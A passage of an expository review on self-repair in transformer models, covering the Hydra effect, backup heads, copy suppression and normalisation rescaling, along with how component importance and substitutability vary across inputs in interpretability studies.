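In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, and the other attention layers hardly changed. Researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. So if one of these middle layers added 4 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 1.2.

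Compensation changes the ranking because it varies between layers. A uniform 70% would shrink every score but keep the order. Early layers had large ablation effects but almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct contribution to replace. Compensation became more predictable with depth and peaked at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. It faded in the last layers. Two layers with equally strong direct effects can therefore get very different ablation scores because of their position.

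The name "Hydra" describes only some of the compensation. Late MLP layers in this model tend to reduce the logit of the most likely token, and they do so less when an attention layer that promoted the token is removed. In the earlier layers, most of the compensation came from other attention layers, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers suppressing the token less. In that case no other component takes over the removed layer's role, so a search for a replacement would find none even though the output largely recovers.

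The experiment covers only one model on factual prompts. Because it ablates whole layers, it cannot show which heads responded, or whether heads in the same layer could have replaced one another. McGrath and colleagues still suggested that more important components are generally more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, the errors in an ablation ranking will mostly affect the components that researchers most want to find.

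### Searching for backups with conditional co-ablation

Once researchers know that backups exist, they can search for them by removing the leading components first and then scoring the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a general method. The researcher supplies a primary set S, for instance the three name movers, and the method measures how much the effect of every other component u grows when S is gone. It uses the change in all of the model's logits, so it needs no correct answer. With z as the list of logits:

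effect of u with S in place = z(intact) − z(without u)

effect of u with S removed = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

The method reduces each list of changes v to one number, its size:

size(v) = average over prompts of Σ p(w) · (v(w) − v̄)², summed over all tokens w

Here p(w) is the probability that the intact model gives to token w, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The size is therefore a weighted variance. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero, as it should, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The score is the growth in size:

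score of u = size(effect of u with S removed) − size(effect of u with S in place)

A component scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions, however important it is. Scoring the 141 heads outside the primary set took 283 ablated runs per prompt, two for each head and one shared run without the name movers.

#### Why scores from the intact network can miss a backup

The paper proves that some backups are invisible to ordinary scores by constructing a small example. Suppose the logits are

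z = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

where w is a fixed push towards the right answer, q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 once it is removed, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. A second component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing, and neither does ablating n. The gradient for the backup is (1 − q) · w, which is 0, the same as for n. Any score that uses only a component's activation, gradient and single ablation effect must therefore give the two components the same value. Once the primary set is removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. The output is still intact because b is 1, but ablating the backup now removes the whole push w, while ablating n still does nothing.

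The proof covers only those three kinds of information, and the intact network contains others. In GPT-2 small, how strongly each head attends to "Mary" on a normal run is an excellent guide to which heads are backups, and so is how closely the size of a head's output rises and falls with that of the name movers. The first measurement requires knowing what name movers attend to, but neither requires removing any components. Other evidence from the intact network can therefore partly make up for what importance scores miss.

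#### What the growth in effect consists of

The paper extends the interaction between two components, which is the change in one component's effect when the other is removed, to a primary set of any size:

effect of u with S removed − effect of u with S in place = Σ I(u, R), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S

Here I(u, R) is the interaction among u and all members of R, the part of their joint effect that single effects and interactions among fewer of them do not explain. The proof writes each joint effect as a sum of single effects and interactions. The effect of u with S removed is the joint effect of S and u minus the joint effect of S, so every term without u cancels. For three name movers, seven interaction terms remain for each candidate: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three.

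The higher-order terms matter when any one of A, B and u is enough to produce the output. Every pair then has an interaction of 0, but removing both A and B raises the effect of u from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 small, though, most of the information was in the pairs. A version of the score that used only interactions with single name movers did nearly as well as the full score, which needed half as many runs because it measures the sum directly. However, the full score doesn't show which name mover a backup stands in for, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

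#### How well it works

The paper tested how well different scores pick out the eight documented backups from the other 133 heads. It measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best importance score from the intact model (a corrected gradient estimate) | 0.665 |
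| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with a matched wrong primary set | about 0.40 |

The third row shows that removing the name movers is not enough to bring the backups to the top of the list. Heads that matter with or without the name movers still rank highly until their original effects are subtracted. The last row uses the 16 sets of three heads, out of 5,000 random sets, that were most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the output. Removing those sets did not bring out the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed and can't be explained by the size of the disturbance.

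A ranking can have a high AUC and still place heads that are not known backups near the top. The top eight heads contained four of the eight known backups, and the top twenty contained six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be unlisted backups, and the paper presents evidence for two of them. Conditional co-ablation's margin over single ablation also depends on the replacement value. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the AUC improved to 0.753 for single ablation and 0.974 for conditional co-ablation.

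The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. The paper therefore includes a second list of five heads, chosen without removing anything, that look like name movers but have weak direct effects. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single ablation. This makes it less likely that the original labels produced the result, though choosing heads with weak direct effects is bound to put single ablation at a disadvantage.

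The paper also tested whether the selected heads contribute to the recovery. With the name movers removed, freezing the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, reduced the correct name's lead by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups reduced it by 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest gradient scores reduced it by 1.36, although none of them were documented backups. A large reduction shows that the frozen heads matter once the name movers are gone, but it does not show that they are the replacements.

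Evidence from other behaviours and models is more limited. Across twelve cases in which the paper measured recovery directly, the method's ranking agreed with the measured ranking in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the paper removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in every model, 6.7 times as much on average. For heads chosen by the corrected gradient score, computed on the intact models, the average was 6.9 times. By this measure, the method has no clear advantage outside GPT-2 small over the scores it is meant to improve on. Damage is a doubtful measure of success, though, because removing heads that are essential for other reasons also does a lot of damage.

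The main limitation is that the researcher must supply the primary set. The set can be incomplete, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but it should contain few other heads. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, and using the S-inhibition heads instead gave 0.69. In GPT-2 small, the primary set came from earlier work that found the name movers by their direct effects.

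### A behaviour with no compact backup

Searches for a backup sometimes fail. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with something like a storm. They measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred nouns for things. They tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

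The researchers ranked connections between components instead of the components themselves, using a gradient estimate averaged over several points. To test a set of connections, they ran the model on the "flooded" prompt but gave those connections their activations from the "inspected" prompt. The set's faithfulness is the share of the difference in output between the two prompts that this restores. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models, so the circuits are fairly large.

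When Punzo and colleagues replaced the activations on the top 20 connections in this ranking with those from the opposite prompt, faithfulness fell to between 0.01 and 0.06 in all four models. No other group of 20 they tried brought it below 0.58. They then looked for a backup circuit by deleting connections and rerunning the whole search on the rest. The best new circuit reached a faithfulness of at most 0.06 after they deleted the top 20, and no new circuit reached 0.001 after they deleted the full original circuit.

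The search that deleted only the top 20 connections is the more informative of the two. A circuit that includes up to 13% of all connections may already contain the backups, in which case deleting it would remove them too. Deleting only 20 connections avoids this problem, and that search still found no backups. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup could be spread over many connections, or could show up only with other data or another output measure.

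The position of the top connections plausibly explains this. One of the highest-scoring connections in these models runs from the input to the first MLP block, which contributes little directly to the answer but prepares information about the verb for later layers. If that information is lost, later components lack the input they would need to compensate. The name movers and their backups, by contrast, are close together near the end of the network, where any of them can still read "Mary". A network can therefore have redundant late components but no substitute for an early step, and a ranking that includes both may put the early step first for that reason.

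The method of removal could also explain some of the contrast. Zero-ablating a name mover removes its output, so a backup only has to replace what is missing. In the animacy experiment, the replaced connections carried evidence for the opposite answer, which a backup would have had to outweigh. GPT-2 small, which was tested in both studies, showed clear backups for names but no compact backup for animacy, which suggests that redundancy depends on the behaviour as well as the model. Using the same kind of removal for both tasks would be a fairer test.

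## Why do other components make up for a removed one?

In GPT-2 small, backup heads took over part of the removed name movers' function. In the Chinchilla model, late MLP layers had been counteracting the removed layer's effect on the output, and they did so less after its removal. The output recovers in both cases, so the kind of compensation cannot be determined from the size of the recovery.

Rushing and Nanda measured the recovery for single heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated passage and defined:

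self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Its output on an unrelated passage would add almost nothing to that logit, so substituting that output changes the head's direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If nothing later in the network responds, self-repair is 0. A negative value for such a head means that later components also got worse, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage.

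Rushing and Nanda averaged their results over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, because most heads have a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens. They found self-repair in the later layers of all the model families they tested, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but it was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. Even for heads with clear self-repair on average, there was almost none on some tokens. On others it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a helpful head made the correct token more likely. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect hardly predicted the result of ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clean explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

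### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some of the repair needs no later head or neuron at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If ablating a head shortens the stream, the factor drops to a smaller value S′, and everything still in the stream counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this final normalisation, the result is:

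change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5. If the head's direct effect is only 0.15, the logit rises by 0.2 − 0.153 = 0.047, and the head gets a negative ablation score even though its direct effect favoured the correct token.

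The stream tends to shrink because components that favour the same token write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. Pythia models run each layer's heads and MLP block in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a last-layer head. On the tokens where this head's direct effect was largest, S′ was smaller than S in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

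Across models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because the percentages for individual tokens were so extreme that Rushing and Nanda limited each one to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They note that it could partly reflect rescaling outweighing the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. Researchers can remove this source of repair by freezing the scale factor at its normal value during an ablation.

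### Neurons and heads that write against a prediction

The second contribution comes from later components that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues had found this effect in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda, who call the cancelling "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure", looked for the effect in single neurons.

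Researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M and identified, for each token, the neuron in that block that compensated most for the loss. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit on the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

However, picking the top neuron on every token is bound to find large changes, and many other neurons changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out. The top neurons also varied with the text. For the Pythia head, no neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. A ranking of opposing neurons from one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to another prompt.

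McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe one opposing head much more fully in *Copy Suppression*. The head is L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from 0), one of the two that Wang and colleagues found lowering the logit of the correct name. It mainly lowers the logits of tokens that earlier components predict and that already appear in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which helps the right answer, "war".

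They tested the steps separately. For 96% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when they fed the head the signal that a token was predicted, it attended to that token more than to any other. For 85% of tokens, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and the head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

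On the indirect-object prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Ablating the name movers leaves L10H7 with less of a prediction to suppress, so the correct name recovers some of its lead. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this dependence by changing only the input that L10H7 and the second opposing head, L11H10, receive from the name movers. When they replaced that input with activations from prompts about unrelated names, both heads attended about equally to the two names in the original prompt. After the name movers were ablated, these two heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in direct effects among later heads. This may well explain a good part of the compensation that *Conditional Co-Ablation* found outside the eight documented backups.

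Opposing heads can also make up for each other. When L10H7 suppresses a token, L11H10 has a weaker prediction to respond to. If we ablate L10H7, L11H10 therefore suppresses more, so L10H7's ablation score understates how much it normally suppresses.

### How backup heads differ

Much of the remaining repair on the names task comes from backup heads, which raise the logit of the name they attend to. McDougall and colleagues compared the weights of the name movers with those of later heads and found that the two groups respond to a copied name in opposite ways:

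| | Opposing heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When the name movers copy "Mary" | attend more to "Mary" | attend less to "Mary" |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | lower its logit | raise its logit |
| After ablation of the name movers | suppress "Mary" less | copy "Mary" more |

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Most backup heads hardly changed, so another part of that output must suppress them. Nobody has yet identified what that part encodes.

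Rushing and Nanda suggest that a network might contain such heads because each layer corrects errors that remain in the stream's current prediction. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads can then make the same correction, and the output of the first to make it also signals that it has been made. They found that the backups copy names on some ordinary text, even without ablation. The backups also began copying names when they received the stream that the name movers normally read. When they added the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into its own input, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added, as we would expect if the output signals that no more correction is needed.

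They call the hypothesis speculative and give evidence against it. Induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have backups, perhaps because every prompt needs them. If the hypothesis is right, self-repair is a by-product of how the network normally refines a prediction. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout, which deletes random activations during training, does not seem to be the full explanation.

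### From deletion to dose

An ablation shows a later component in only two states, before and after, so we cannot tell whether it would change gradually as the earlier signal weakened or only once that signal was almost gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore varied the earlier signal in steps in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). They argue that self-repair has a single explanation, a fixed response that already operates before any ablation.

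Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement x has a false partner x′ that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each of four models, made by different companies, they first found one or two neurons that carry a little over half of the verdict, which they call the core. If a core neuron has activation a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, they set it to

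a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ, where m = [a(x) + a(x′)]/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

The dose λ is +1 in the normal run. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner statement. If the activation is 3 on the original statement and 1 on its partner, then a(λ) = 2 + λ. Zero ablation would set this neuron to 0, a dose of −2, which goes beyond removing the signal and pushes the neuron past its value on the partner statement.

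With the core at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured a later component r by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core has the mirror-image dose. The component's contribution E is the resulting fall in the correct verdict's lead, in logits. A positive E means that the component supports the correct verdict, and a negative E that it opposes it. They propose that E follows a straight line:

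E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on, while one with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more to the verdict as the core's signal weakens.

#### One neuron at five doses

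A neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model is a good example. For true statements, the fitted line is E(λ) = −0.404 − 0.399λ. The last column below shows, for comparison, a hypothetical switch with almost the same end points that does nothing until the core's signal has gone:

| Dose | State of the core | Fitted line | Hypothetical switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | normal | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| +½ | signal halved | −0.60 | −0.80 |
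| 0 | signal removed | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| −½ | signal half inverted | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| −1 | signal fully inverted | about 0 | 0 |

On a normal run, the neuron lowers the correct verdict's lead by 0.80. Removing the core's signal halves this reduction, so the neuron appears to make up for 0.40 of the loss even though it never increases the lead. The researchers fitted the line only to doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured the half doses, where the two predictions differ by 0.20. The results deviated from the line by at most 2.1% of the neuron's full range of responses, well under that difference. However, this neuron was chosen for illustration and is one of the best fits.

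#### Results for all the components

Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose 97 components, mostly single neurons, whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Of these, 81 come after a core neuron and can respond to it. Of those 81, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

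At the half doses, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a component's range. Each component needed separate "own" values for true and false statements. With one shared value, the line for Mistral predicted worse than using each component's average.

The size of the compensation varied a lot between models. In Gemma, a single neuron restored 17% of the lost lead on true statements and 25% on false ones when the core was fully inverted. In Llama, the leading counterweight provided less than 2% of the lead that remained on true statements. Both models already had counterweights before instruction tuning (training that teaches a model to follow requests), so that training did not create them.

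Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 30% because they swap an activation for another natural one instead of removing it, so the residual stream vector does not necessarily get shorter. They note that their result does not carry over to ablations that delete a component's output.

Some evidence suggests that the slopes reflect the network's wiring. The more closely a component's input weights matched the core's output vector, the larger its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, the match does not predict the sign of the slope, and it predicts the component's effect on a normal run about as well as it predicts the slope.

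### Does a backup switch on, or does an opposition relax?

The main evidence in this dispute comes from the intermediate doses. A component that switches on to compensate should keep its normal contribution until the core has weakened past some threshold, whereas one that was already opposing the core should start to relax at the smallest reduction. The held-out doses clearly favour gradual change over one sharp threshold shared by all prompts, but they do not establish that the change is linear. By the statistic that Ahmad and colleagues use, a curve with a quadratic term fitted the same 324 averages about six times better than a straight line, and joining neighbouring measurements fitted them about four times better. They accept that the test shows a smooth response but does not rule out other smooth curves.

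Averaging could also hide thresholds. The test compares means over 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. If a component switched on abruptly for each pair, but at doses spread evenly between +1 and −1 across pairs, the means would still fall on a straight line. To rule this out, we would need to see gradual change on individual prompts.

#### The heads of the names task

Ahmad and colleagues ran a second test on the heads that researchers coined the term "backup" to describe. In GPT-2 small, they varied the dose of two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten later heads from the indirect-object circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times the next largest. The other six were five backup heads, with slopes between −0.127 and −0.018, and the third name mover, which also contributed more as the two earlier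 ones weakened.

The word "counterweight" is slightly misleading for some of these heads because it refers only to the slope. It also covers a component that supports the correct answer on a normal run and supports it more when the core weakens. One such counterweight in Mistral contributes +0.22 normally and +0.30 with the core's signal removed. The backups, which already contribute weakly on a normal run, seem to be of this kind. Both descriptions are therefore partly right for them, since they take over some of the work, but only because weaker name movers hold them back less, not because they switch on.

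Inverted doses help test whether the backup heads respond to which name is copied or only to whether one is copied, which deletion cannot do. At a dose of −1, the two name movers copy the wrong name at full strength. A backup that responded only to the absence of a copied name would be most active near 0 and show little activity at both ends. A roughly straight line through all three doses instead suggests that these heads respond to which name the name movers copy.

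Three of the ten heads did not follow the law:

- L11H10, the second opposing head, had a curved response. It reads the name movers largely through L10H7, and when the researchers also fixed L10H7 at the matching dose, the response became nearly straight.
- L10H1 and L10H6 had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response, although both are on the list of backups. Deletion may activate them in a way that swapping names does not, or their response may be too small to detect with 300 pairs of prompts.

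The count of seven also depends on details of the analysis. All ten heads had reliable slopes under the convention that the researchers used for the true/false task. When they left out the normal run instead, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and one head did qualify even though it comes before the name movers and so cannot respond to them.

#### Where the law may not apply

The evidence for the law comes from one main task, measured at a single answer token, and from components that the researchers selected for their recognisable vocabulary. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about networks in general. The law also applies only to doses between −1 and +1, the range between the two natural activations. Outside that range, responses level off, and only ten of the 68 components stayed on their lines.

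Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range. Replacing one of the two name movers with its average output gave a dose beyond ±1 for 40% of the prompt pairs, and for 8% with the other. The same ablation amounts to a different dose on each prompt, which could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found. But their text has no natural pairs of opposite prompts, so the dose axis doesn't apply to it directly. Ahmad and colleagues leave such settings to future work.

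They also say their results don't rule out a component that barely responds on a normal run and activates only after an ablation. Their selection method could easily miss such a component, since it doesn't have to write words about truth or falsehood. There is good evidence so far for gradual responses in most of the components tested, but it doesn't show that gradual responses explain all self-repair.

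### What a low or negative score can mean

The distinction matters for rankings because a component can get the same ablation score whether the component after it is a backup or an opposing one. The first row below is the earlier backup example, in which B replaces 0.7 of A's output. In the second row, the rest of the network supplies 0.7, A adds 1, and B subtracts 0.7 in response to A, so the normal output is again 1.

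| | Output without A | Output without B | Output without both | Effect of A | Effect of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.7 |
| B opposes A | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | +0.7 |

A scores 0.3 and the interaction is +0.7 in both cases, so a positive interaction does not show that B can replace A. Freezing B at its normal output does not distinguish the cases either, because A then scores 1 in both. Measuring either B's effect on a normal run or the output after removing both components does distinguish them. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which looks for effects that grow once A is removed, would score the backup high and the opposing component low, since the opposing component's effect shrinks.

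A's low score therefore understates its contribution only if B is a backup. If B opposes A, the score of 0.3 fairly measures what A adds overall, because B subtracts part of A's effect whenever A is present. A's direct effect of 1 then overstates its contribution.

A negative score doesn't show that a component is harmful. L10H7 reduces the correct name's lead on the indirect-object prompt, but on web text in general it reduces the model's error, because many of the repetitions it suppresses are wrong. Rescaling can also produce a negative score for a component that writes in favour of the answer, as in the example with a direct effect of 0.15.

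A component can score near zero because two parts of its contribution cancel. For another neuron in Mistral, the line is E(λ) = 0.095 − 0.093λ. The neuron contributes only 0.002 on a normal run, so a ranking would put it with the components that do nothing, but removing the core's signal raises its contribution to 0.095. With a single deletion, it would look like a dormant backup that had just switched on. Measuring its contribution with the core's signal at half strength could distinguish these explanations, because it would be about 0.05 if the line holds and almost zero if the neuron switches on only when the signal disappears.

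How much these errors matter depends on what the ranking is for. Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers searching for a circuit only have to decide whether each component belongs in it. The leading components should usually still be identified despite repair, as Heimersheim and Nanda also noted. Borderline components are more likely to be misjudged, because the amount of repair varies between components.

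## Do redundant components exchange ranks from one input to another?

None of the studies discussed here reports how often redundant components exchange ranks from one input to another. One could measure this directly by scoring the same few named heads, such as the name movers and backups in GPT-2 small, on each of many prompts and counting how often one outranks another. Some studies average the scores over prompts before ranking the heads, and averaged rankings are often fairly stable, at least near the top. Others measure something related, such as which head can best replace another, and those results vary a good deal with the input.

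Components can exchange ranks often even when the average is stable, as the earlier calculation showed, and self-repair, which varies from token to token, should add to these exchanges in ablation scores. These are only reasons to expect exchanges. Li and Subramani's lists of top neurons, which changed almost completely from one example to the next, come closest to a measurement, but they don't show whether the neurons that replaced each other had the same function.

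### Which head can replace another

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measure how much of the damage from removing one head another head in the same layer can undo on a given input. They call this conditional functional substitutability. For heads i and j, they remove head i, multiply head j's output by a factor α, and try a range of values for α, such as 0 to 3. The score is the share of the damage that disappears at the best value:

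S(i→j) = 1 − [smallest D(i removed, j multiplied by α)] / D(i removed)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their normal values and is 0 when they have not moved. A score of 1 means head j can make up for all the damage, and a score of 0 means no tested value of α helps.

As an illustration, suppose that a layer has heads A, B and C, and that we measure D on two images:

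| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing A | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Damage from removing B | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Damage from removing C | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Damage left with A removed and B at its best factor | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Damage left with A removed and C at its best factor | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| S(A→B) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| S(A→C) | 0.25 | 0.70 |

On image 1, for example, S(A→B) is 1 − 0.012/0.040 = 0.70. The best substitute for A changes from B to C between the images, but the importance ranking is A, B, C on both. Conversely, A and B could remain each other's best substitutes on every image while the top rank alternates between them.

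#### How the best substitute varies with the image

Chen and colleagues tested six heads in each of 12 layers of an image model, with five candidate substitutes for each head, and counted how often each candidate was the best one across 32 images. For the median head, the most frequent best substitute was best on only 31.25% of the images. Picking a candidate at random for each image would give a similar figure, about 29% on average, because some candidate always gets picked more than a fifth of the time. On average, 4.97 of a head's five candidates were best on at least one image, and random choice would give almost exactly 5.

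The results look much less random when the two images are versions of the same picture:

| Second image | Heads with the same best substitute (median) | Rank correlation of all substitution scores (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Same picture, mild colour change | 83.3% | 0.955 |
| Same picture, flipped horizontally | 50.0% | 0.870 |
| Different picture | 16.7% | 0.334 |
| Expected from random choice | 20% on average | 0 |

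The percentages correspond to five, three and one out of six heads, so they probably count agreement within a layer. If so, the 16.7% median for different pictures is what random choice would give.

The main evidence against noise is that the best substitute usually stays the same when the picture changes slightly. If the five candidates were equally good and tiny numerical differences decided between them, a mild colour change would reshuffle them as thoroughly as a new picture, and agreement would be about 20% in both cases. Agreement was 83.3%, so the best substitute depends on the picture. This does not show that the choice follows anything meaningful in the picture, such as the object it contains, because any score that varies smoothly with the input will change little when the input does. Comparing different pictures of the same kind of object would test that better.

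The heads' scores partly carry over between different pictures, with a correlation of 0.334. Because this correlation covers the scores of all the heads together, it may arise because some heads are easier to replace than others whatever the picture.

The measure also leaves out the purest cases of redundancy, where removing a head does no damage for another head to undo. Chen and colleagues exclude heads whose removal causes a divergence below 0.00001, because dividing by such small numbers makes the scores unstable. A high score shows only that head j could replace head i if something changed head j's strength by the right factor. Head j cannot respond to the loss of head i on its own, as a backup head in a later layer can, because heads i and j are in the same layer.

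#### Importance and the choice of substitute

A substitute recovered 37% of the damage on average when both the candidate and the factor were chosen to give the best result on each image. Candidates chosen in other ways, including at random and by importance, recovered 20% to 26% when the factor was still adjusted for each image. Part of the difference comes from picking the best of five results after seeing them, which will beat any fixed choice even if all five candidates are equally good on average.

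A head's importance only weakly predicts whether it can replace another head. Chen and colleagues measured importance with Taylor importance, the gradient method that Michel and colleagues used for pruning, and found a rank correlation of 0.24 with substitutability. Five measures based on the similarity of two heads or the size of a head's output had correlations between −0.02 and 0.02, so heads with similar weights or outputs are not especially likely to be good substitutes.

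Importance was also a poor guide to which heads should stay when several had to go. In the last layer of another image model, which has 12 heads, Chen and colleagues tried every way of keeping three, six or nine heads on 448 images. They compared the best subset with the heads that had the highest Taylor importance:

| Heads kept | Divergence with the best subset | Divergence with the most important heads | Reduction |
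|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 62% |
| 6 of 12 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 75% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 81% |

The best subset's result is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the subset by the same divergence they then reported. They also trained a small network to choose the subset based on the model's state just before the layer, without access to the results of any removal on the test images. Its choices still reduced the divergence by 43% to 49% compared with Taylor importance. This comparison is fairer, although the small network had learned from thousands of joint removals and the Taylor score had not.

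Substitutability generally grew with model size. The best available substitute recovered 34% of the damage in the smallest of four image models and 60% in the largest, and 27% to 44% in Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. But larger models usually have more heads per layer to choose from, so the best substitute is likely to be better even if the average pair of heads is no more interchangeable. When Chen and colleagues allowed only two candidates per head, the steady rise disappeared in the image models (34%, 29%, 29% and 37%) but remained in Qwen2.5, where recovery rose from 16% to 27%. Exchanges of rank may be more common in larger models if they depend on how many good substitutes a head has, but the experiments did not test this.

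### Different circuits for the same copying task

Photographs differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference changed the best substitute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied how common the input words were in the model's training data. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the sixth word. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture of the bands. To rule out other differences, the researchers used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across the bands.

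They searched for a circuit in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each model they ran the search three times for each of the four bands and the control, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, tests connections between components one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with its value on a prompt in which the repeated words are random, and permanently removes the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold. In Pythia-410M, it kept about 4% of the 80,581 connections.

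Searches on different word-frequency bands found circuits with different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits, so a difference between two circuits need not reflect word frequency. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, connections found in only one band also improved performance on the others. The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers could also exchange internal activations between bands, which suggests that the models represent the task in the same way for common and rare words.

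Redundancy is a plausible explanation, because a search that removes connections one at a time may keep either of two equivalent ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that small differences in word frequency can determine which one it keeps. That would be close to an exchange of ranks, since a small change in the input would change which connection the researcher sees. However, the search records only which connections survive, not how they rank, and each circuit comes from about a thousand prompts instead of one.

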